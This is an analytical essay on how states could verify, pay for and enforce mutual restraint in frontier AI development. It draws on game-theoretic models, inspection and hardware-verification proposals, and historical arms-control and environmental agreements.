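Talk helps in the laboratory. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) compared pairs of players who could send non-binding messages before choosing with pairs who could not. Sometimes one player sent a message and sometimes both did. Cooper and colleagues report that in games where one strategy was less risky, as in the stag hunt, messages from both players always led to the better equilibrium, while a message from one player did not. In games with a cooperative strategy, a message from one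 player helped, but messages from both did not always reduce coordination failures.

The stag hunt result likely arises because a lone sender announces the risky choice but learns nothing about the receiver, including whether the receiver believed the announcement. For states in an assurance game, this favours joint declarations over a leader's unilateral announcement. But the experiments probably overstate how well diplomacy would work, since the players knew what game they were in. Among states, the follower may mainly doubt whether the leader has assurance-game preferences at all.

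The political scientist Andrew Kydd addressed this doubt in a 2000 article and in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). His answer was costly signals, gestures that a trustworthy state is willing to make and an untrustworthy one is not. Such a gesture must require enough sacrifice to deter a state that only wants to exploit the other's trust, but not so much sacrifice, or leave the sender so vulnerable, that a trustworthy state also refuses.

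In the running example, suppose both states will race unless one sends a signal that persuades the other to restrain. The sender then gains R − P if it is trustworthy and restrains too, or T − P if it is tempted and races. A leader is tempted only when its C is below 0.39, and it then gains no more than 0.17 from deceiving the follower, because it already expects to win. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by slightly more than 0.17 therefore separates trustworthy leaders from tempted ones. A tempted follower can gain up to 0.46, so a trustworthy follower would have to give up almost three times as much to prove itself.

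This suggests that the leader should make the first gesture, because it can prove its intentions more easily and the follower needs more convincing. Leaders in a technological contest may resist this conclusion, since they tend to see themselves as the party giving something up.

Both sums are still enormous if the state has to throw the money away. The best signals put little burden on a state that intends to restrain and a heavy one on a state that does not. Insurance has this property, because a leader that keeps its word never pays. If the leader promised the follower more than 0.17 if a race occurred, and the follower could collect it, no tempted leader would gain from making the promise. Opening data centres to inspectors works similarly, because it exposes a government that is secretly racing but takes only some privacy from one with nothing to hide.

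### How good an inspection has to be

Inspections raise confidence by giving a racing state a chance to be found out. Suppose that a state begins with a confidence of π that its rival is restraining, and that an inspection detects a racing rival with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, its confidence rises to

π/[π + (1 − π)(1 − d)]

The next table shows how high d must be to bring the follower to its threshold when C is 3, with and without the two promises of 0.05.

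| Follower's initial confidence | No promise | Insurance | Sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 88% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% | 71% | No inspection needed |
| 70% | 61% | 32% | No inspection needed |

Verification and payment are therefore partial substitutes, even for a state that does not want to cheat. If inspectors have at most a 60% chance of detecting cheating, the follower with an initial confidence of 30% will not restrain itself on that evidence alone, but it will if it also receives the sure payment. A designer who cannot improve the inspections can calculate how large a payment would make up for their limits.

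These figures treat an inspection as a single test before the follower decides. Continuing inspections also reduce the follower's exposure, because if it discovers the leader's race in time, it can start racing again and get P instead of S. If the leader has the same chance of catching the follower, T falls too, for the reasons given in the discussion of retaliation. The follower's threshold drops from 86% to 39% if each side has a 25% chance of timely discovery, and to 19% if each has a 50% chance. If only the follower can detect a breach, a 50% chance lowers its threshold only to 75%.

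Most of the reduction thus comes from making the follower's own racing easier to detect. The follower would rather not race if the leader restrains, but it may race to protect itself in case the leader doesn't. Once the leader is likely to discover the follower's race and respond, racing is no longer a good hedge. A follower might reasonably object that this makes its fallback worse without making it any safer, and it would have a strong case for demanding access to the leader's sites in return.

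### Transparency that endangers security

States often refuse inspections that would serve this purpose. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must show compliance clearly enough for the other side to trust the agreement, without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. As Katzke and Futerman summarise the argument, inspectors who check that an army lacks one weapon may learn which weapons it does have. If monitoring would reveal too much, the inspected state may prefer to pay for an arms race.

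Leaked information lowers R. For the follower with a margin of 0.02, a leak that lowers R by more than 0.02 would turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Intrusive inspections, which are meant to make it safe for a state to act on its preference for restraint, could therefore remove that preference.

In a later paper, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) tied the difficulty to how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and to how far the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. Inspections must be more intrusive when the uses look alike, and they reveal more sensitive information when the technology is widely integrated.

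Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general does badly on both counts, but they think a superintelligence project would do well. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would depend on a superintelligence that had not yet been built. States could limit leaks by keeping training computers away from those that run military AI. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

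Their optimism seems too strong for frontier AI. The chips and data centres that could train a superintelligence are part of the economy, even if the finished system may not be. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from the assumptions that Katzke and Futerman hoped to avoid: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that rapid improvements in algorithms let a given number of chips do much more, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. Their ratings for several kinds of agreement are below.

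| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Mutual restraint on frontier AI falls mainly in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues thought states could not verify it in 2025 but could within a few years. One of their schemes would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked. That centre could test claims about a state's computing without revealing the underlying data. They focus on chips because chips are physical and so easier to control than data or algorithms.

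The forecast depends on five years of serious effort, and governments that do not yet trust each other have little reason to fund it. But a state that develops verification tools before any treaty exists can later accept deals it would otherwise have to refuse, and the effort may also signal its intentions.

Other proposals depend less on new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace them. Verification could then begin sooner, but the added transparency brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) arranges more than 20 mechanisms in six layers, each of which could cover the whole verification task. Using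 several layers would let states rely less on any one tool, including the most intrusive.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rivals could trust the hardware used for verification. It discusses attaching an extra processor to each AI chip, which could report what the chip had done or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. A rival may suspect that the manufacturer has hidden a back door in this processor. Two blocs could therefore each supply a processor built to the same specification and have the device lock if the outputs differed. They could also place one bloc's tamper-proof casing inside the other's.

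Random checks would help to expose tampering during manufacture. If inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie put the chance of detection at 63% for a batch of 1,000. By the same formula, it is 95% for a batch of 3,000 but under 10% for a batch of 100. Sampling is therefore good at exposing the large-scale cheating that a secret training programme would need, but poor at preventing theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a finished model.

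### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Even good verification helps only if a state has time to act on what it learns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which that time runs out. The states in the model face a prisoner's dilemma (R = 2.5, T = 3.2, P = 1, S = 0.6), so monitoring has to deter them as well as reassure them. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the underlying national values.

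The follower begins six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks to nothing as the gap closes. The leader can respond effectively only if it discovers the breach within those 12 months.

The window shrinks because the pause stops capabilities research but not the growth of computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. The visible gap between the two states stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips with which to close it. Gan assumes that research speeds up less than proportionally with computing power, so the follower's research capacity doubles once a year. Its secret programme could catch up in 8.61 months if it started after 12 months of full compliance,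 and in 5.74 months if it started after 24.

The agreement can last only if monitoring deters breaches and still leaves both states better off than in a race. Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, so it catches a breach within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A state that breaches gets 1 if caught and 3.2 if not, while a state that complies gets 2.5. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make compliance the better choice, so m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring also reduces each state's payoff by 27m, and joint restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither state will accept an m above 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

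| Month of the pause | Time to catch up, in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff from joint restraint after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The model supports the pause only until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. The pause never begins if monitoring costs twice as much, but at half the cost the states can accept a shorter window, and the pause lasts until month 31.8. By then, the follower would need longer to catch up than the time left in the planned 36-month pause, so the leader would restart before a breakout could succeed.

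Delay also shortens the pause. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. It moves to the same month if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. An agreement that also limited the growth of computing power would therefore postpone that date, and one that stopped the growth would postpone it indefinitely. Gan does not analyse such a limit, which would require both states to give up the benefits of more computing for ordinary uses. He finds that a verified promise to match each other's safety research extends the pause to month 25.5, because safer cooperation is worth more to both sides.

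The dates depend on a contestable assumption in Gan's model, that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes the frozen frontier. In his own calibration, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The dates therefore matter most if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a state could use it to attack.

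The model also shows that monitoring can be enough to deter a rival but far from enough to reassure. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. This is tolerable to a government that is sure its rival makes the same calculation. A government that is less sure would want a better chance of detection, but the most monitoring that both states would accept at the start of the pause gives only a 49% chance of detection. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes. If he also counted the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe, the states would accept even less monitoring.

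The shrinking window for timely discovery matters in an assurance game too, even though Gan models states that are tempted to cheat. Suppose the follower in the running example has a C of 3 and each side has a 32% chance of timely discovery, as at the start of Gan's pause. The follower's threshold is then 32%. If monitoring stays the same while the window shrinks as in Gan's model, the chance of discovery falls to 17% by month 24 and the threshold rises to 50%. The exact figures mean little because they come from combining two illustrative models, but the result suggests that a follower that trusted the agreement at the start could reasonably leave two years later without any new reason for suspicion.

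Verification has the least time to work between closely matched rivals. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two could not begin a pause at the basic monitoring cost, but they could if that cost were halved. In the running example, close competitors are also the states most likely to be in an assurance game, so reassurance is most likely to be the right remedy where verification has to work fastest.

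## What past agreements show

If the remedy has to match the problem, money or threats should have secured compliance from states that wanted to cheat, and inspections should have secured it from states that mainly feared being cheated. Agreements with the wrong remedy should have failed. Six agreements signed between 1911 and 1994 allow a rough check. Three relied largely on payment and two on mutual assurance, while Ukraine's disarmament combined payment with assurance.

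### Why some agreements pay and others threaten

Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, argued that the remedy states choose depends on who harms whom. When states harm each other, as when two fleets overfish the same waters, each can answer a breach by resuming the old practice, so they tend to write narrow agreements based on reciprocity. When only one state causes the harm, as when an upstream country pollutes a river, the victim cannot respond in kind and has to link the problem to another issue. It tends to use sanctions if it is stronger than the state causing the harm, and rewards if it is weaker. In one of their cases, the Netherlands, at the mouth of the Rhine, paid part of the cost of keeping salt from French mines out of the river.

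This division is independent of the one between temptation and mistrust. Two states that harm each other may be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and reciprocity can help in both. Mitchell and Keilbach explain which remedy states choose, which doesn't show whether the remedy works. A victim's strength helps only if the victim can use it on the issue at hand, as the United States found when it tried to protect its seals.

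### A share of the sealskins

The fur seals of the North Pacific breed on a few islands and spend much of the year at sea. The largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States had acquired with Alaska. *The Fur Seals Convention* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1912) describes the problem from the American point of view. Hunters on land could take surplus young males and spare the breeding stock, but hunters at sea could not tell the sexes apart. Females made up 50% to 85% of the catch at sea, and many left a pup to starve on the beach. The American catch on land was about 100,000 skins in most years from 1870 to 1889. By 1911 it had fallen to 12,006, slightly less than the roughly 12,700 that Japanese ships took from the herd at sea.

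Without a payment, Japan and Canada had little reason to stop hunting seals at sea. Canada had no seal islands and Japan's were minor, so they would have gained almost nothing from joint restraint. A country that kept hunting after the others stopped would have had a recovering herd to itself. The United States wanted sealing at sea to end whatever anyone else did, which makes this a suasion problem in Martin's terms.

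The United States tried several other approaches before it paid. Its warships seized Canadian sealing schooners until an arbitration tribunal ruled in 1893 that it had no right to. The tribunal also banned sealing within 60 miles of the Pribilofs, among other rules, but the seals usually fed about three times as far out. In 1897 the United States banned its own citizens from sealing at sea as a sign of good faith, and got no concession in return. Canada's fleet shrank, but Japan sent more ships because the tribunal's rules did not bind it. Congress considered a bill to kill the entire herd and sell the skins if other countries would not agree to protect it.

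Under *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) banned sealing at sea and divided the catch on land. The United States and Russia each gave 15% of their skins to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan gave 10% of its own catch to each of the other three. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan, which it would recover in skins. It guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year. In a year when it stopped commercial killing altogether, it would instead pay each of them $10,000, which it could also recover later, with 4% interest. It owed nothing in years when it suspended killing because the herd had fallen below 100,000.

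Japan's 15 percent share of the American catch would have been 1,801 skins in 1911, about a seventh of what its own fleet took. The American catch would have had to reach about 85,000 for Japan's share to match its fleet's catch. Japan could accept far fewer skins because it needed no ships or crews to get them, and because the herd was disappearing. If Japan had refused and the convention had collapsed, it would have faced a continued race for the last seals.

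Canada received as much of the American catch as Japan did, even though the House committee knew of no Canadian schooners at work in 1911. The payment makes sense as an inducement not to resume sealing, since a recovering herd would have brought the Canadian fleet back. A negotiator who based payments on how much sealing each country was currently doing would have offered Canada nothing, and might have lost the herd a second time.

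The convention also had penalties. Any party's navy could seize an offending ship outside another party's territorial waters, although only the ship's own government could try the crew. The parties closed their ports to sealers and banned imports of uncertified skins. The American government auctioned its own skins in London, so British membership probably did much to shut poachers out of the market.

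The convention lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941, by which time the herd numbered well over a million. It is the clearest success for payment among the six. Moving the hunt ashore wasted fewer seals, which created a surplus that the parties could count and divide every season. An AI agreement would lack this advantage, because a pause in development creates a surplus mainly by lowering the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can count or transfer that reduction in risk.

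### Money and trade threats in the Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. The United States risked no loss by joining, because it stood to gain from cutting its CFCs even if no other country did the same. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits over the long run, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States cut its CFCs alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion.

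China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987 because they expected to build a great many refrigerators, and the substitutes for CFCs cost more. At the time, they used few CFCs. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover poorer countries' costs of complying. Its initial budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the budget rose to $240 million. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

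The Fund's first $240 million was less than 0.01% of the benefit that American officials expected for the United States alone. The Fund cost so little because it covered the recipients' costs but gave them no share of the payers' gains. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries failed to exploit a fairly strong bargaining position. On that view, they settled for close to the least they would have accepted. A state asked to forgo frontier AI would know much better than they did what its consent was worth.

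Barrett gives more credit to the treaty's trade restrictions. Parties may not trade with non-parties in the banned chemicals or in products that contain them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he had argued more generally that treaties succeed by restructuring states' incentives. The trade ban does this because a country that stays out loses more trade as others join. Suppose a country gains 2 by continuing to use CFCs but would lose 5 if it could trade with nobody. If its losses are proportional to the members' share of its trade, it will join once they account for more than 40%. Paying it 1 to join lowers that figure to 20%. The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem with a tipping point, because each country's best choice now depends on what the others do. The protocol also could not enter into force until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption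 had ratified it, so the first members formed a large bloc.

The threat was credible because carrying it out would have helped the countries that made it. Without a trade ban, CFC production could have moved to non-members, partly wasting the members' efforts. Barrett reports that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. They also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, but dropped the idea because experts thought it unworkable.

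It is hard to say how much the money mattered. The trade restrictions were already in the 1987 text, but China and India joined only after the Fund existed, which suggests that payment mattered to them. However, the restrictions on products had not yet taken effect in 1987, so staying out was also becoming more harmful to a country's trade in those years. South Korea, which exported large numbers of cars and appliances, probably had more to fear from the trade ban than to gain from the Fund, so payment may have persuaded some states and trade restrictions others.

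Barrett also warns that conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone depletion harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. The leading AI developers would gain no comparable new market from restraint on frontier AI.

### What went wrong with Kyoto

The climate negotiations that followed show that an assurance can fail to persuade tempted states. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto conference of 1997, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others matched it, and they refused again. Such offers would have suited an assurance game, but these governments stood to gain more by letting Europe cut alone, or perhaps did not want cuts of that size at all.

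Kyoto also included payments, but they did little to restrain emissions. Russia's limit was its 1990 level of emissions, and by 2005 its emissions were 28.7% below that because its economy had collapsed and been restructured. In Barrett's account, Russia joined because the limit gave it surplus permits, so the other countries rewarded it for signing and for reductions that had already happened.

A related scheme paid factories to destroy HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms during the manufacture of a refrigerant. Barrett cites Michael Wara's calculation that some producers could earn almost twice as much from the resulting credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant so they could destroy more of the by-product. Wara estimated that paying for the phase-out directly would have cost under €100 million and saved €4.6 billion. The Multilateral Fund,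 by contrast, paid the cost of change. A buyer of restraint in AI could repeat the HFC-23 scheme's mistake if it paid so much for each data centre closed that building one in order to close it became profitable.

### Reactors and fuel oil for North Korea

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. It had one small working reactor and was building two larger ones, and American officials thought the three together could yield enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The United States had considered bombing the site that June but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. Although the United States was far stronger than North Korea, it still chose to pay. This fits Mitchell and Keilbach's scheme only if a victim's strength includes just the force it dares to use.

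The payment consisted of two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, plus 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The reactors were expected to cost about $4.6 billion, with South Korea and Japan paying most of it. The oil cost the United States about $400 million in total. The United States also promised to move towards normal diplomatic and trade relations and to give formal assurances against the use of nuclear weapons.

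The United States asked North Korea to forgo nuclear weapons while keeping its own arsenal. What North Korea stood to gain or lose is much harder to establish than the price of the deal. It wanted electricity and money, but it had also lost its Soviet protector and faced a superpower, the United States, with which it had never signed a peace treaty.

The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years under international inspection, and about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in sealed storage. The reactors were due in 2003, but builders did not start pouring the foundations until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002, and the agreement collapsed within months. Fuel oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested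 a plutonium weapon.

One reading is that North Korea took the payment, kept to the limits inspectors could check, and gave in to the temptation to cheat where they could not, so the payment needed better enforcement behind it. Others think North Korea mainly wanted an end to American hostility and started enriching uranium as a hedge when the promised relations did not arrive. The enrichment effort began in the late 1990s, so the harder line Washington took after 2001 cannot have caused it. But by the late 1990s Congress had been slow to fund the oil and the United States had eased few sanctions, so a weaker version of the second account remains plausible. North Korea may also have valued its programme as something to sell.

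The schedule made either outcome more likely. North Korea did not have to dismantle anything until the reactors were well advanced, and the United States did not have to deliver the reactors' key nuclear parts until inspectors had accounted for past plutonium production. Each side left its hardest step until late, and the agreement collapsed before either took it. The partners had spent well over $1 billion on reactors that never ran. Even so, eight years without new plutonium was valuable if the American estimates were even roughly right.

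### Inspections between Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil offer the best evidence for reassurance. Under military governments, both developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each had reason to wonder what the other intended. Neither appears to have firmly decided to build a bomb. A bomb would have given either country little advantage if the other then built one, and both wanted foreign credit and technology that secret nuclear work put at risk.

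Argentina and Brazil built confidence gradually. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River. Their elected presidents issued a joint nuclear declaration in 1985 and then visited each other's enrichment plants. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to track their nuclear material. Inspectors from each country check the other's sites. In December 1991 another agreement added the International Atomic Energy Agency as an inspector.

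Neither Brazil nor Argentina paid the other, and their joint nuclear inspection agency costs only a few million dollars a year. The arrangement still works, and neither country has built a nuclear weapon. The limits were also mild, because both could go on enriching uranium and Brazil could continue work on a nuclear submarine. If each preferred joint restraint but needed to be sure of the other, then under the theory, they needed inspections rather than side payments.

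But the inspections came late. By 1991 the presidents had toured the secret plants, and Brazil had publicly closed a shaft its air force had dug for a possible nuclear test. Much of the reassurance came from the end of military rule and the visits. ABACC may have mattered more for preserving confidence than for creating it. Its job was also easier than inspecting frontier AI would be, because enrichment plants are few and nuclear material can be weighed. The two rivals were close enough in capability that neither was asking the other to accept permanent inferiority.

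### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. American leaders accepted this because they expected to lose little. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. As with its cuts in CFCs, the United States did not need payment or guarantees from other states to give up these weapons.

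The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and operated largely behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

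The Soviet leadership seems to have had a positive temptation to build a weapon that its rival had given up, and a treaty without detection or punishment did nothing to discourage it. But Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote after he moved to the United States that he had sincerely believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. If his superiors shared that belief, they may have had assurance-game preferences but too little confidence that the Americans were complying, in which case inspections could have helped.

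Alibek's later experience counts against this reading. In late 1991 he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the American programme had ended. By his account, officials in Moscow wanted the delegation to report the opposite. People whose careers depended on the Soviet programme had a reason to keep it going whatever the Americans did. An inspection may therefore persuade the inspector without changing his government's conduct. Models that treat each state as a single decision-maker leave out this possibility.

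Inspections would have been hard to design in any case, because laboratories that make vaccines look much like laboratories that make weapons. After 1992, Britain, the United States and Russia tried to arrange visits to one another's sites, but the effort failed because of disputes over access. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, saying it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman described this conflict between transparency and security, and in this respect frontier AI is more like biology than uranium.

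### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not use the weapons. To have its own arsenal, it would have had to gain control of the warheads and maintain them while its economy was collapsing and both Washington and Moscow wanted them gone. But Russia was a powerful neighbour, and some Russian politicians questioned Ukraine's borders. Ukraine's government asked for money, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and protection.

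Ukraine got most of the first two. In a joint statement of January 1994, Russia agreed to supply 100 tons of fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations within ten months, and Ukraine agreed to send at least 200 warheads to Russia in the same period. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost and promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help with dismantlement. Russia also wrote off some Ukrainian debt. The exchange went well, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

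Ukraine received weaker protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek action by the Security Council if another state attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to fight. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and refused to join the consultations Ukraine requested, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. Britain and the United States responded with sanctions, money and arms, but sent no troops.

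Payment therefore got the buyers what they wanted, but the assurances failed Ukraine. The outcomes differed partly because Ukraine could stop shipping warheads if the fuel stopped arriving, but had no way to hold the other parties to the memorandum once the warheads were gone. The guarantors' promise was also weak, and they gave up little by making or breaking it.

Russia's invasion does not show that Ukraine should have kept the nuclear weapons it gave up. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that only a nuclear deterrent would protect Ukraine from Russia, and later events have made his argument look stronger. But trying to take control of the warheads might have provoked a Russian attack or left Ukraine poor and isolated. Governments considering an offer to forgo frontier AI are likely to remember the invasion more clearly than these risks.

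### How far the cases support the claim

| Agreement | Apparent problem | Main remedies | Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | Japan and Canada tempted | Shares of skins, import ban, patrols | Held for about 30 years | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Poorer states tempted | Compliance costs paid, trade threat | Near-universal participation | Yes, but payment and threat are hard to separate |
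| North Korea, 1994 | Temptation, fear or both | Reactors, fuel oil, promised relations | Partial freeze for eight years, then collapse | Either way |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Mistrust | Mutual inspections | Still in force | Yes, but an easy test |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Temptation or mistrust | A promise without inspections | Secret Soviet breach | Either way |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Forgoing under threat | Fuel, money, security assurances | Disarmament, then invasion | Only for the disarmament |

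Past agreements fit the claim reasonably well, but partly because the claim is hard to contradict. If the Soviet Union was tempted, its breach shows the need for enforcement, and if it was afraid, the breach shows the need for verification. Because the claim can explain the breach either way, the breach is only weak evidence for it. Ukraine is the most difficult case for the claim, because the other parties responded sensibly to its reluctance to give up the warheads, and the agreement still ended badly for Ukraine, which had complied. A rule based only on whether a state is tempted or mistrustful doesn't adequately account for what happens to the state after it forgoes a weapon.

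Past agreements also cannot show what each remedy would have done alone, because every successful payment in the table came with a penalty or close supervision. The sealers faced seizure and a closed market, and Ukraine received its fuel as it made its shipments. The cases are therefore much stronger evidence for payment backed by enforcement than for payment alone.

Anyone who assigns these payoffs already knows the outcomes, and so may treat Argentina's and Brazil's restraint as proof that they preferred it. The stakes for seals and ozone appear in American records from before the outcome was known, so those two cases deserve more weight. For North Korea and the Soviet Union, observers have to infer leaders' preferences from their actions.

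The six agreements are also a small and biased sample. All six were signed, so the list leaves out states that refused every offer. The number of parties matters too. The fur seal convention had only four, and *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that when a great many countries are involved, cooperation lasts only if there is little to gain from it. Montreal seems to be an exception, perhaps because of the trade threat Barrett describes. Frontier AI has few serious contenders at present, so in that respect the fur seal convention is a closer parallel than Montreal.

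Past agreements differ most from one on frontier AI in how much a state could gain by cheating. The Soviet Union broke the germ weapons ban for almost two decades without gaining a decisive advantage, and North Korea's secret enrichment did not let it dominate its neighbours. The other parties had time to find out and respond, but they might not have that time after a breakout in frontier AI.

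## What to offer which state: forms of inducement for frontier AI

An inducement to restrain frontier AI is of little use if the recipient can break the agreement before anyone responds. Some of the things a leader could most easily offer, such as advanced chips, would shorten the time for a response. A designer therefore has to choose the form of an offer as carefully as its size, and four questions help to compare the options:

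- Does it lower the state's temptation or its exposure?
- Does it make a breakout easier?
- Can the giver withdraw it after a breach?
- Does its value keep pace with what the state gives up?

The last question matters because frontier AI could become far more valuable during an agreement, while a sum fixed at signing would stay the same.

| Offer | What it lowers | Easier breakout? | Can the giver withdraw it? | Keeps pace? |
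|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or trade concessions | Either | Somewhat, since money buys chips and engineers | Future payments and tariff cuts only | No |
| Share of AI revenue | Either | Somewhat | Future payments only | Yes, with commercial gains |
| Access to models | Either | Yes, if the recipient can copy them | Yes, if the giver runs them | Only if access follows the frontier |
| Computing power | Either | Yes, more than any other offer | Rented time, yes; delivered chips, no | Only with new supplies |
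| Safety techniques | Unclear; may raise temptation | Yes, if they work in a hurry | No | Partly |
| Security guarantees | Exposure | No | Yes, even when the recipient needs them | Only if the guarantor stays strong |
| Insurance fund | Exposure | Not before it pays out | Yes, a state in breach gets nothing | Only if the fund grows |

The first four forms lower temptation if the recipient gets them only while both states restrain themselves. If the recipient keeps getting them even while the giver races, they also lower exposure, which is what a state asked to forgo frontier AI needs.

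Most published proposals of this kind fall under benefit sharing. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things a leader can share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or financial proceeds such as company profits and tax revenue. They suggest that states could make these benefits depend on compliance with safety rules, but warn that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities or intensify competition.

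That warning applies most to computing power. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so a leader that bought restraint with chips could end up unable to afford the monitoring the agreement then needed. It would be safer for the leader to rent out time in its own data centres, where it could watch how customers used the chips and cut them off. The leader faces the same choice with access to models. It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once another state has them.

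Sharing safety techniques can increase the temptation to race. In the running example, a new technique that cut the chance of losing control from 15% to 5% without slowing the follower down would leave it tempted to race whenever its C was below 10.4, instead of 2.79. (This and the other new figures for the running example come from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.) Gan finds that matched safety research prolongs a pause, but in his model such research can also make the agreement itself safer. The running example leaves out this benefit because it treats a state that pauses as perfectly safe. The leader should be readier to share methods that take time, such as long periods of testing, than methods that would also help a state in a hurry.

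Security guarantees suit an ally that fears a third country but do little for a follower that fears the guarantor. Ukraine's experience will make any government cautious about relying on them. An insurance fund requires less trust if a neutral body holds the money, but a fund large enough to matter at signing may look small after several more years of AI progress.

### Sharing the prize

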